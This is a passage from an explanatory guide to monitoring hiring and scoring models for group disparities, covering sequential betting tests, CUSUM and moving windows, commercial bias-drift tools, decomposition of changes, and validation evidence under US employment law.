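If the two groups have the same selection rate, Y₀ − Y₁ is zero on average, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever λ is. The sceptic may base λ on everything she has seen so far, but not on the pair about to arrive, so no strategy can raise her expected wealth above 1. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

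The operator raises an alert when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 20. Suppose a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 against a fair model. She could stop betting as soon as she reached it. Since her wealth is never negative, her expected wealth would then be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible because betting against a fair model can't raise her expected wealth above its starting value. This result, Ville's inequality, dates from 1939. It covers the whole life of the monitor, so the operator can check after every applicant, stop early, or continue for longer than planned, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

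Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far also gives a p-value that remains valid however often anyone looks. After the six rounds above, it is 1/1.46, or 0.68, which is too high to count as evidence.

If the operator ends monitoring permanently without having raised an alert, Chugg and colleagues allow one last step. The operator draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and raises an alert if wealth is at least U/α. With α = 0.05, a final wealth of 8 would give a 40% chance of an alert. The mathematics is sound, but an employer might struggle to explain to a regulator why it acted on a random draw.

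### How much to bet and how long it takes

A bad choice of λ can't cause extra false alarms, but it can stop the monitor from detecting anything. The hiring screen now selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. Only the applicant from A succeeds in 31% of pairs, and only the applicant from B in 19%. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth per pair is

0.31 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.19 × ln(1 − λ)

Growth is highest at λ = 0.24, where wealth takes a little over 200 pairs on average to reach 20. At λ = 0.05 it takes about 560. At λ = 0.5 growth is negative, so the sceptic typically goes broke even though she is right about the model.

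Nobody knows the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm called Online Newton Step to set λ from past results. The algorithm starts λ at zero, moves it towards whichever group has been doing better and takes smaller steps as data accumulate, always keeping λ between −0.5 and 0.5. The delays in the next table are optimistic because they assume the best fixed λ from the start, while the algorithm takes time to adjust λ.

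| Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap | Average number of pairs before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | 75 |
| 50% | 38% | 12 points | 210 |
| 50% | 44% | 6 points | 850 |
| 50% | 47% | 3 points | 3,400 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait. The hiring screen gets 400 applicants from group B a year, so a gap of three points, as at launch, would take years to set off an alert. Chugg and colleagues prove a general bound for their own choice of λ. If Δ is the gap and τ is the number of pairs before an alert, then, up to a constant factor,

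average τ ≤ (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

Because of the logarithm, the wait grows slightly more than fourfold each time the gap halves. The bound is useful for this kind of comparison but not for planning. With the constants from the proof, the bound is about 69,000 pairs for a 12-point gap, more than 300 times the figure in the table. An operator that needs to know its likely delay should simulate it with its own volumes and rates.

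### Uneven arrivals and uneven samples

Applicants from the two groups don't arrive in pairs, so Chugg and colleagues wait to bet until each group has at least one new decision. If one group has several by then, they bet using the average of those decisions.

The method can also correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting, the same technique that recovers missing outcomes from random acceptance. Suppose half of each group's applicants live in the north and half in the south, but 80% of the decisions that reach the auditor come from the north. Each northern decision gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each southern one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

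Large weights could push the sceptic's wealth below zero, so the method multiplies every bet by 1 divided by twice the largest weight, which is 0.2 here. This has the same effect on the bound as a gap one-fifth the size, making the bound more than 25 times as long. When the auditor has only estimates of the population shares, the method still works if the auditor knows how wrong they could be, but it is even slower.

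### Tolerating a small gap

With enough data, the basic test will eventually raise an alert about any lasting gap, however trivial. That is the same weakness that significance tests have with a vendor's millions of applicants. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that tolerates a gap of up to ε. The sceptic splits her money between two bets, one for each direction:

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − ε)

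Each bet starts at 1, and the operator raises an alert when either reaches 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% false alarm rate. The delay depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the hiring screen's 12-point gap takes about 750 pairs to detect instead of 210, even with the best fixed bet.

The paper's stated range for λ includes negative numbers, but in this version λ must not fall below zero. With equal group rates, a tolerance of 0.05 and a λ of −0.5, for example, the average multiplier is 1.025. Expected wealth then rises even though the model complies, so the limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed.

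In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) check after each decision whether the data better fit a gap above or below a tolerance of 0.05 (5 percentage points). They stop when one fits sufficiently better. They tested models that predict income, comparing men and women, with up to 4,000 decisions per run and 20 runs per model. For two models with a 17-point gap in selection rates, the audit needed about 200 decisions and was right every time. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,400 decisions, and 25% to 30% of runs ended with no verdict. For a 7.5-point gap in true positive rates, 80% of runs ended with no verdict, although a single test on all 3,362 available cases at once got the right answer every time.

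Unlike the basic betting test, in which low wealth shows only that the sceptic has failed to make money, this audit can conclude that a model complies. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their stopping thresholds from a simpler problem and don't claim an exact error rate. In one case, the audit judged a compliant model non-compliant in two of the 20 runs. A betting test could also show compliance if it included a second, reversed bet. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) use one in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* to show that a treatment's benefit is too small to matter, and the same idea could show that a gap is within its tolerance.

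### A sequential test of the four-fifths rule

Chugg and colleagues test differences between rates, but a small change to the payoff gives a test of the impact ratio. Let p₀ be the selection rate of the group selected more often and p₁ the rate of the other group. The impact ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when 0.8 × p₀ − p₁ is zero or less, which suggests the payoff

1 + λ(0.8 × Y₀ − Y₁), with λ between 0 and 1

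| Higher group's applicant | Lower group's applicant | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Rejected | 1 + 0.8λ |
| Selected | Selected | 1 − 0.2λ |
| Rejected | Selected | 1 − λ |
| Rejected | Rejected | 1 |

No multiplier is negative, because λ is at most 1. The average multiplier is 1 + λ(0.8 × p₀ − p₁), which can't exceed 1 if the true ratio is 0.8 or more. Ville's inequality therefore applies as before, and alerting at a wealth of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. The operator has to name the group with the higher rate before monitoring starts. If it doesn't know which group to name, it can run one bet in each direction and alert when the wealth of either reaches 40.

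An alert from this test is strong evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8, whereas an observed ratio below 0.8 with a significant difference shows only that the true rates are unequal. The test needs far more data when the true ratio is close to 0.8. If selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60, the best fixed bet needs about 240 pairs. At the hiring screen's ratio of 0.76, it needs about 6,000, which would take the employer more than a decade to collect. A more selective employer with the same ratio but rates of 10% and 7.6% would need nearly 50,000.

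A small employer can therefore use the test to catch severe disparities early, but it will provide little information about borderline ones. A vendor that screens thousands of people a week can also use it for disparities near the threshold.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They use databases of complaints to test whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. The payoff is 1 + λ(X − β × population share), where X is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. They replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, with β set to 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports. Correcting for 29 groups raised the wealth needed to flag a group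 from 10 to 290, but wealth grows exponentially when a disparity is real, so the correction added little delay. Unlike decision logs, complaints can make a group look more harmed than it is if its members complain more readily.

### Experiments on credit, census and insurance data

Chugg and colleagues compared their method with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. They ran these tests on successive batches of data, either at the same significance level every time or with the level halved for each new batch.

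| Data | Groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | With and without university education | 3.4 points in true positive rates |
| US census | With and without sight problems | 9 points in true positive rates |
| Health insurance (synthetic) | Men and women | Average predicted risk of 23.5% and 17.4% |

Each test was run 300 times on the credit and census data, both on the original model and on a version made fair by adding the gap back to the lower group's predictions. Permutation tests at a constant significance level were occasionally faster than betting, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Halving the level reduced false alarms but made the permutation tests slower than betting. Betting's false alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit throughout, and betting almost always had the shortest delay for a given false alarm rate.

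The insurance experiment tested the weighting with three sampling plans, the most lopsided of which took 70% of people from the southwest. Under that plan, the betting test was slower than with an even sample, as the theory predicts, but still faster than permutation tests that used an even sample.

These results are good evidence against common misuses of ordinary tests. They don't show that betting is the best sequential method, because halving the significance level is a crude correction and Chugg and colleagues deliberately left out other sequential tests. All the data came from standard research datasets, none from a live system.

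### The price of looking at any time

More recent work on clinical and educational trials compares betting tests with tests that have a planned sample size or schedule. Comparing success rates under two treatments is the same statistical problem as comparing selection rates in two groups. Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, simulated medical trials just large enough for an ordinary test to detect a real effect 80% of the time, and ran a betting test on them that learns its bets from the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated pupils' test scores. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 200 patients per group, with success rates of 30% and 45% and 20 looks at the data.

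| Simulation | Planned test detects the effect | Betting detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Zampieri, one final test | 80% | 48% to 50% |
| *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 200 pupils per group | 52% | 17% to 21% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 20 planned looks | 86% | 72% |

The loss is substantial, partly because betting raises fewer false alarms than its limit allows. In the pupil simulation, the false alarm rate was about 2% against a limit of 5%, because the guarantee covers monitoring that goes on forever and the trial stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. By that point, betting had detected the effect 89% to 95% of the time. In Zampieri's trials, the tests that raised an alert typically did so about halfway through, which has some value when every further decision may harm somebody.

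Sokolova and Sokolov also show that the detection rate depends on λ. Betting detected the effect 72% of the time with the best fixed value, 0.31, but 12% of the time at 0.10 and 59% at 0.50. For comparison, uncorrected tests at each of the 20 looks gave false alarms in 14.8% of trials when the intended rate was 2.5%.

They report that the result reverses when someone checks after every pair of patients, with the group-sequential design detecting the effect only 10% of the time and the betting method 75%. That probably comes more from how they set the boundary than from group-sequential designs in general. By the usual large-sample approximation, a boundary of the same shape that allows constant checking would still detect this effect about 86% of the time. A z-statistic computed from the first few patients is erratic, and a boundary high enough to allow for that would be too high for later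 checks.

A group-sequential design is the better choice for an operator with a fixed timetable and end date. Betting suits a monitor that runs indefinitely, or one that people will consult whenever they are worried. For monitoring several groups, *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) combines the wealth from separate bets, which produces alerts sooner than Bonferroni when many groups are affected.

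### When the gap opens after launch

The guarantee against false alarms holds as long as the two groups' selection rates are equal to each other at every moment, even if both rise and fall with the seasons or the economy. A model that favours group A every spring and group B every autumn may set off an alert, although the groups' rates are equal over the year as a whole.

Chugg and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually raise an alert if a gap opens and then permanently stays above a minimum size. This guarantee doesn't cover a gap that closes again. The test will often catch a temporary gap that lasts long enough, but it could miss one caused by a recruitment campaign that skews selection for six weeks.

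Even a permanent gap can take much longer to detect if the model was fair for a long time first, because the sceptic loses money while there is no gap. Suppose she bets λ = 0.25 on 400 pairs in a year when both groups have a selection rate of 50%. Her wealth typically falls to about 0.0016 by the end of the year. If the hiring screen's 12-point gap then opens, her wealth has to grow more than 12,000-fold to reach 20, which takes about 650 pairs instead of a little over 200.

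Adaptive bets limit the damage but don't remove it. Chugg and colleagues' method guarantees that wealth after 400 pairs is at least 1/400, but by then each new pair moves λ by only about 0.01, so the bets respond slowly to the change. In their proof, the extra delay can be as long as the fair period. When they switched the census model from fair to unfair after 400 rounds, all the tests slowed down. Betting still did better than the permutation tests with halved levels, which began to exceed their false alarm limit.

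One remedy is to restart the test at regular intervals with a wealth of 1, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. Twelve restarts a year would raise the maximum chance of a false alarm that year to 46%, unless the operator divides the 5% among them and accepts slower detection. Methods designed to find changes gradually discount old evidence instead. One of these, CUSUM, was among the three most effective of the five monitoring methods that Kruyt (2023) compared on 13 simulated kinds of bias in a master's thesis, *Towards Fair ML*. The other two were sequential tests.

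## Detecting when a disparity has changed

A betting test on selection rates checks for any lasting difference between two groups. An employer that accepted a small gap at launch instead wants to know whether the gap has changed since. Methods for detecting change compare new decisions with a reference period, a stretch of earlier data that shows the gap's normal pattern. Most of these methods come from factory quality control.

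### Control charts and moving windows

A control chart is the simplest of these methods. The operator computes the gap for each month of the reference period, takes the mean and standard deviation of those gaps, and usually sets limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. A gap outside these limits in any later month raises an alert.

Suppose an employer makes 200 decisions per group each month and selects half of each group. The monthly gap between the groups' selection rates then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so limits set at three standard deviations are 15 points either way. If nothing changes, about one month in 370 falls outside them. If group B's selection rate drops to 40%, each month has only a 16% chance of raising an alert.

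Even with tighter limits, such as those of an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, a monthly check detects the difference between 50% and 40% in only about half of months, and it gives a false alarm every 20 months on average. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 390 decisions per group. No statistic removes the need for more data, so a small employer has to combine several months of decisions.

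A moving window pools data from the latest few months. With a three-month window, the limits shrink to about 9 points. But in the first month after the change, two-thirds of the data in the window comes from before it, so the chance of an alert is only 3%. The chance rises to 24% in the second month and 68% from the third month on. Longer windows detect smaller changes but take longer, and they can miss a gap that lasts only a few weeks.

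### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses instead of judging each month separately. After each month, the operator updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + gap − reference)

The reference is the gap the operator regards as normal or tolerable, plus a small allowance for noise. S starts at zero and triggers an alert when it passes a chosen level. Suppose the operator tolerates a gap of 0.10, adds an allowance of 0.01, and sets the alert level at 0.10, and the model's gap is 0.14 every month.

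| Month | Gap | Gap − reference | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 (alert) |

A control chart with a limit of 0.15 would not have raised an alarm, because the gap didn't reach that limit in any single month. If the gap in the fourth month had been 0.05 instead, S would have fallen to 0.03. S can't go below zero, so a new gap doesn't first have to offset years of equal treatment. That is the advantage over a betting test, in which the sceptic loses money for as long as the model is fair and must win it back once a gap appears.

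The rule above detects only a rise in the gap. Detecting a fall takes a second sum with the signs reversed, and this works properly only if the operator records which group is ahead, because a model that favours group A by 5 points and later favours group B by 5 has the same absolute gap both times. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks signed gaps in true and false positive rates in both directions. In its simulations, outcomes arrive one window late. For any monitor of error rates, the wait for outcomes adds to the time needed to detect a change.

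### False alarms against delay

Two measures describe how well a change detector performs. The average time between false alarms is how long the detector runs, on average, before raising an alert when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time, or the number of decisions, between a real change and the alert. A higher alert threshold lengthens both.

The next table uses the same employer, with 200 decisions per group a month and equal rates of 50% until group B's rate falls. The CUSUM reference is 0.05, half the 10-point change the employer most wants to catch, which is the usual choice. The last two columns are for a control chart with limits that give the same number of false alarms. (The figures are approximations and count only alerts that group B has fallen behind.)

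| CUSUM alert level | Average time between false alarms | CUSUM delay, 10-point fall | CUSUM delay, 5-point fall | Chart delay, 10-point fall | Chart delay, 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 years | 1.8 months | 5 months | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| 0.10 | 22 years | 2.7 months | 10 months | 4.0 months | 21 months |
| 0.15 | 160 years | 3.7 months | 17 months | 10 months | 88 months |

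At the lowest alert level, the two methods are almost equally fast. As the operator allows fewer false alarms, CUSUM becomes faster than the other method, especially for small changes. An employer that tracks five groups in each of ten jobs has 50 monitors, so even if each raises a false alarm only once every 22 years, together they would raise one about every five months.

### Windows that set their own length

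Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, chooses the length of the window from the data. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the steps. The algorithm adds each new observation to the window, tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

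Suppose the employer's gap averages zero for twelve months and 10 points for the next three. If the 15 months are split at the true change, the two averages differ by about 3.1 standard deviations. The difference is 2.4 if the split is one month late and 2.2 if it is two months early. The split with the largest difference therefore also suggests when the change happened, which a CUSUM alert shows less directly. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) notes that users don't have to guess a window size, though the method can be slow on long streams. Davis and colleagues used ADWIN to decide when to recalibrate their surgical models.

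Once ADWIN has discarded the twelve fair months, its window contains only data with the 10-point gap, so it raises no further alerts while the gap stays at that level. This works for a program that only needs up-to-date data for retraining, but an operator who wants the gap closed has to store the old average separately.

### Results on simulated drift

The published tests of CUSUM for this purpose use changes that researchers introduced deliberately. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) changed the mix of patients sent to a cancer detection model and used CUSUM to monitor the model's overall sensitivity, the share of all cancers it found. Even a slight increase in patients aged 80 or over lowered sensitivity rapidly, and CUSUM detected lasting drops quickly with few false alarms. But overall sensitivity can fall when a group the model serves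 badly makes up a larger share of patients, even if the gap between groups has not changed.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) applied CUSUM to the gap itself. They simulated patients for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease (48 in total) and 1,200 patients in each window. The monitor compared patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured with patients who had commercial insurance. It tracked the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever was larger. The first eight windows served as the reference period, and the allowance was 0.005. At window 20, the simulation began lowering the scores of sick patients in the Medicaid or uninsured group. Roy and colleagues tried three alert levels, each a multiple of the gap's standard deviation in the reference period.

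| Alert level | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 |

At the middle level, the average delay is about 3,000 patients. This average excludes the eight runs in which the monitor never detected the change. Excluding missed changes makes the stricter settings look faster than they are, because they miss more.

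The errors were also uneven across the three sets of artificial patients, which the averages don't show. At the middle alert level, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That second set had the noisiest reference period. Because the alert level was a multiple of that noise, the monitor was least sensitive in the set where the change was hardest to see. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alert level tuned on one population may not work on another, and they don't recommend a default.

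Eight windows is a very short reference period. The gap varied by about 5 points from one window to the next, so an average of eight windows has a standard error of about 1.8 points, several times the half-point allowance. If chance made the reference 3.5 points too low, S would climb by 3 points per window even if the gap had not changed, and would pass the average alert level of 0.31 after about ten windows. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 100 windows. An operator with fewer needs a larger allowance.

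Narla applied the reference of 0.11 and alert level of 0.10 from the worked example to 21 models built from seven independent data sources. Narla adjusted each model to equalise selection rates, then simulated a drift that moved the gap linearly 60% of the way back to its size before the adjustment. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of launch, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged another five models seven or eight steps into the drift and never flagged the other seven.

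Six of those seven had gaps below 0.1 even at the end of the drift, so not raising an alert was correct. The seventh, a model of student performance, reached a gap of about 0.13. If its drift took ten steps, S had reached only about 0.03 by the end, and four more steps at that gap would have triggered an alert.

All five models used the same law school data, so the five detections are weaker evidence than they appear. Some of the immediate alerts depended on how Narla measured the gap. For example, one income-prediction model had a gap of 0.373 after adjustment, but only 0.078 once Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. Narla doesn't report the average time between false alarms. For an employer making 200 decisions per group a month, the same rule would give a false alarm about every 16 months if the true gap were exactly 0.10, and less than once in 50 years if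 it were 0.05.

### Estimating the disparity now

Monitoring software can also mislead by averaging over a model's whole life. If a model treats two groups equally for three years and then develops a 10-point gap, the lifetime average gap takes another three years to reach 5 points.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that recalculates group rates as decisions arrive and marks every moment when a gap passes a limit. Its basic command calculates a rate over the entire history, so users have to add a time limit to get the recent rate. In the month of Google Play Store moderation decisions they examined, automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content each day. For German, the daily share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would hide. The tool can pull rates based on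 little data towards an expected value, but its alerts don't include a significance test.

A short window discards data. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, avoid this when the operator knows how each decision changes the population. They explain the idea with a coin whose chance of heads shifts by a known amount after every toss. If someone subtracts the accumulated shift from each result, all the tosses become evidence about the coin's original chance of heads, and adding up the shifts then gives its chance now:

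estimate now = average of (each result − shift before it) + total shift so far

Suppose a bank's loan defaults steadily lower a group's average credit score by 10 points over a year, and applicants' scores average 645 over that year. On average, applicants arrived after the group's score had fallen 5 points, so the group's average was about 650 at the start and is about 640 now. In simulated lending, the monitor's estimates stayed close to the true gap between two groups. They also showed that a profit-seeking bank became fairer over time than one that lent at equal rates to the people in each group who would repay.

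The method depends on knowing the size of each shift. The bank in the simulation knows that a default lowers a borrower's score by one point, but an employer that switches job boards doesn't know how much next month's applicants will differ. The interval that Henzinger and colleagues compute is also valid only for each moment taken separately, so an operator who checks it repeatedly and acts the first time it excludes zero will again get more false alarms. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) provides intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously, but its monitors estimate bias up to the present and assume that the system's behaviour is stable. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) extends the method of Henzinger and colleagues to report both the average bias so far and the current value.

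### What commercial tools compute

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a monitor that recalculates a chosen disparity for each window of live decisions. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example in which the monitor checks a difference in selection rates every two days against an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. The monitor computes a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the disparity on random resamples of the data. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

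IBM's monitor compares a user-specified group with a reference group. In IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale*, the impact ratio is the only measure computed by default. IBM's *Fairness evaluations* (2025) gives 0.8 as the lower bound for this kind of ratio. Users also set a minimum sample size, but the document does not describe a significance test.

These rules behave very differently on the same data. The table shows each rule's chance of raising an alert in a month with 200 decisions per group, assuming AWS uses a 95% confidence interval.

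| True selection rates | Interval wholly outside ±0.1 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% and 10% | Under 0.1% | 23% |
| 50% and 38% | 6% | 67% |
| 10% and 5% | Under 0.1% | 90% |

The AWS rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it hardly ever catches the hiring screen's 12-point gap, and it cannot detect the disparity at a selective employer that chooses one group half as often as the other. Two-day windows would make detection even harder, because this employer would have about 13 decisions per group in each window and the observed gap would have to exceed 40 points to trigger an alarm. The ratio rule catches both real disparities most of the time, but at a selective employer it also gives a false alarm in nearly one month in four. Neither rule carries evidence over from one window to the next, so a small, steady excess never adds up as it does in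 CUSUM.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of AWS's monitor by the engineers who built it, using census data with a true gap of about 20 points. The alerts were almost always right with about 2,000 records. With 200, they were right more than 80% of the time in two of three set-ups and slightly less often in the third. The engineers made 200 records and five bootstrap rounds the defaults. The estimated width of the bootstrap interval is typically off by about a third with five rounds. When no alert was due, five rounds was the only setting that didn't become reliable with more data.

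Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs new customers to open-source software that compares each group's rates with those in the training data. Users have to set the acceptable gap themselves, and the guide mentions no confidence interval for it.

DataRobot, another vendor, divides each group's score by that of the best-scoring group, with a default threshold of 0.8. Its *Bias and Fairness reference* describes a check that labels some groups as having too little data, and gives the example of 100 women in a dataset with 10,000 men. That may be too cautious, because if the model selected 50% of the men and 20% of the women, the gap would be about six standard errors.

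The default notifications are a more serious problem. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, a model becomes "At Risk" when more than one protected feature is below the threshold, and "Failing" when more than two are. A protected feature is a whole category, such as race or sex. Taken literally, these rules mean that an employer monitoring race and sex would get no notification about a model that selected no Black applicants, provided it treated men and women alike. The model could never be marked "Failing", because that takes three features. DataRobot's *Fairness* describes a chart of each group's score over time, which would show the problem to anyone who looked. Anyone installing such a tool should test it on a log with a known, severe disparity and check that an alert arrives.

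### When the reference period already contains a disparity

A monitor that looks only for change won't flag a gap that was there when monitoring began, whatever its size. In a test by Nigenda and colleagues, the existing gap was 20 points. When they set the allowed range at 1.1 times that gap, the monitor raised no alert once it had enough data, as intended. When they narrowed the range to about 11 points either way, the same data raised an alert almost every time.

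Software can set the baseline without anybody noticing. AWS's *Create a Bias Drift Baseline* has the user run the model on a validation dataset before monitoring begins, and the software suggests a baseline from the results. AWS's *Bias Drift Violations* explains that each later run is compared with the constraints in that baseline. If the model already disadvantaged a group in the validation data, an operator who accepts the suggested limits without checking them may set a baseline that treats the disparity as normal. Validation data can also differ from live data. If the validation data comes from current employees and the live data from applicants, the first alert may reflect the difference between those populations rather than any change since launch.

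Updating the reference can also hide a gradual change. Suppose an employer compares each month only with the month before, and the gap widens by half a point a month. Chance moves the difference between two consecutive months by about 7 points, so the monitor is very unlikely to detect the trend, even though the gap grows by 12 points in two years. Resetting the reference after every retraining can hide larger steps in the same way. Four retrainings that each add 3 points to the gap could all go undetected.

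The remedy is to run two monitors on the same decisions. One compares the current gap with a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the model's history. The other compares it with the gap during the original launch period, which the operator keeps as the baseline even after updates.

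## Finding the cause of an alert and rechecking the model's validity

An alert shows the operator that a gap is too wide or has changed, but not why. Some causes require a new model, while others are unrelated to the model. If the disparity is real, the employer also needs to know whether the score still predicts good work, because the legal justification for using the score depends on that.

### Data errors first

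A fault in the data is the easiest explanation to check. It often produces a jump on a single date, in one office or one file format, while applicant pools usually change more gradually. The investigator can count the missing and unusual values in each input, for each group, before and after the gap changed. In the earlier simulation where a fault downgraded every woman's postgraduate degree, this count would have shown the number of women with such degrees falling to zero overnight. The investigator should also check whether the share of applicants who report their group has changed, since a redesigned form can change the measured gap by itself.

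A list of the inputs that shifted most is a reasonable guide to where to look next for the cause, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the effect. *Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between input shifts and disparities on several datasets, including one on students at an Australian university, grouped by citizenship. In both later periods, the disadvantaged group's inputs had shifted more than the other group's, but the gap in error rates was 6 points against that group in the first period and 7 points in its favour in the second. Disparities did tend to be larger when the most important inputs shifted a lot for one group.

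### Splitting the change into parts

Earlier, group B's pooled selection rate fell from 45% to 33% although neither of two jobs had changed its rates. The formula that split a pooled gap between two groups can also split a change between two dates. Demographers, who use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages, call it a Kitagawa decomposition:

change in pooled rate = sum over jobs of (change in share × average rate) + sum over jobs of (change in rate × average share)

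The averages are now over the two dates. The share of group B's applications going to the job with a 60% selection rate fell from 50% to 10%, and the share going to the job with a 30% rate rose from 50% to 90%. The first sum is −0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = −0.12. The second is zero, because no job's rate changed. The entire 12-point fall in group B's selection rate comes from the change in which jobs its members applied for, so retraining the model would be a waste of effort. The investigator should look at advertising and referrals.

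Real changes usually combine a shift in where people apply with a change in selection rates. If the second job's selection rate for group B had also fallen from 30% to 25%, the pooled rate would have fallen by 16.5 points, to 28.5%. The decomposition attributes 13 of those points to the shift in where people applied and 3.5 to the lower selection rate.

Whether a change is attributed to composition or to rates depends on the categories used. If less experienced people start applying to the same job, the effect appears as a changed rate when the data are split by job, but most of it appears as a change in composition when the data are split by job and experience.

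The same arithmetic works for error rates. The change in the gap between two groups equals the change in one group's rate minus the change in the other's, so calculating each change separately shows which group's rate moved. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) applies this to a chest X-ray model trained on one dataset and used on another. The model wrongly reported "no finding" more often for both sexes on the new data, but the gap widened mainly because of the increase among women.

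### Replaying applicants through both versions

If the model and the applicants changed at about the same time, the operator can separate the two effects by running the old and new versions of the model on both the earlier and later applicants. The operator could do this, for example, if the hiring screen's gap had grown from 3 to 12 points in a year that also included a model update.

| | Old version | New version |
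|---|---|---|
| Applicants at launch | 3 points | 5 points |
| Applicants a year later | 9 points | 12 points |

The model update added 2 or 3 points to the gap, depending on which applicants the comparison uses, and the change in applicants added 6 or 7. Restoring the old version would still leave a 9-point gap.

Running both versions of the model on the same people also removes most of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the original model selected 188 of group B's 400 launch applicants and the updated model selects 172. With two separate groups of 400, this fall of 4 points would not be significant (z is about 1.1). Because the people are the same, only the changed decisions matter. If 20 people went from selected to rejected and 4 went the other way, z is (20 − 4)/√24, or about 3.3, and the update almost certainly lowered the group's selection rate.

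A replay needs the old version of the model, the original inputs and any rules applied on top of the score, so the operator has to store all three. A replay can't show how recruiters would have responded to the new scores or how applicants would have changed their behaviour.

### What the employer has to prove

After confirming a disparity, the investigator checks whether the score is related closely enough to the job to justify it. The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Criterion validation shows a statistical link between scores and job performance. A criterion study can be predictive, scoring applicants and measuring their performance later, or concurrent, scoring current employees. Content validation shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for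 the job. A model that scores applicants on games or on hundreds of facts about them seldom samples the work itself, so its operator will usually need a criterion study.

The leading case on such studies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina with about 650 employees, and until 1964 it reserved the skilled lines of work for white people. It then let Black employees transfer if they passed two tests of general ability, the Beta and the Wonderlic, but few did. Some white employees who already held high-ranking jobs couldn't pass either, and the company didn't require them to.

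Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without him. It compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with rankings by their supervisors in ten groups of jobs. The Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in three groups, at least one of the Wonderlic's two forms did in seven, and the required combination of both tests did in only two. The trial judge accepted the study as proof that the tests were valid. The Supreme Court found four faults with it.

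1. The results were a patchwork, and nobody had analysed what skills the jobs required. The company therefore had no basis for using the tests in jobs outside the study, which is allowed only if there are "no significant differences" between the jobs.
2. The supervisors' instructions were so vague that nobody could tell what they had ranked people on.
3. Most of the jobs were near the top of their lines, but the tests screened people for entry.
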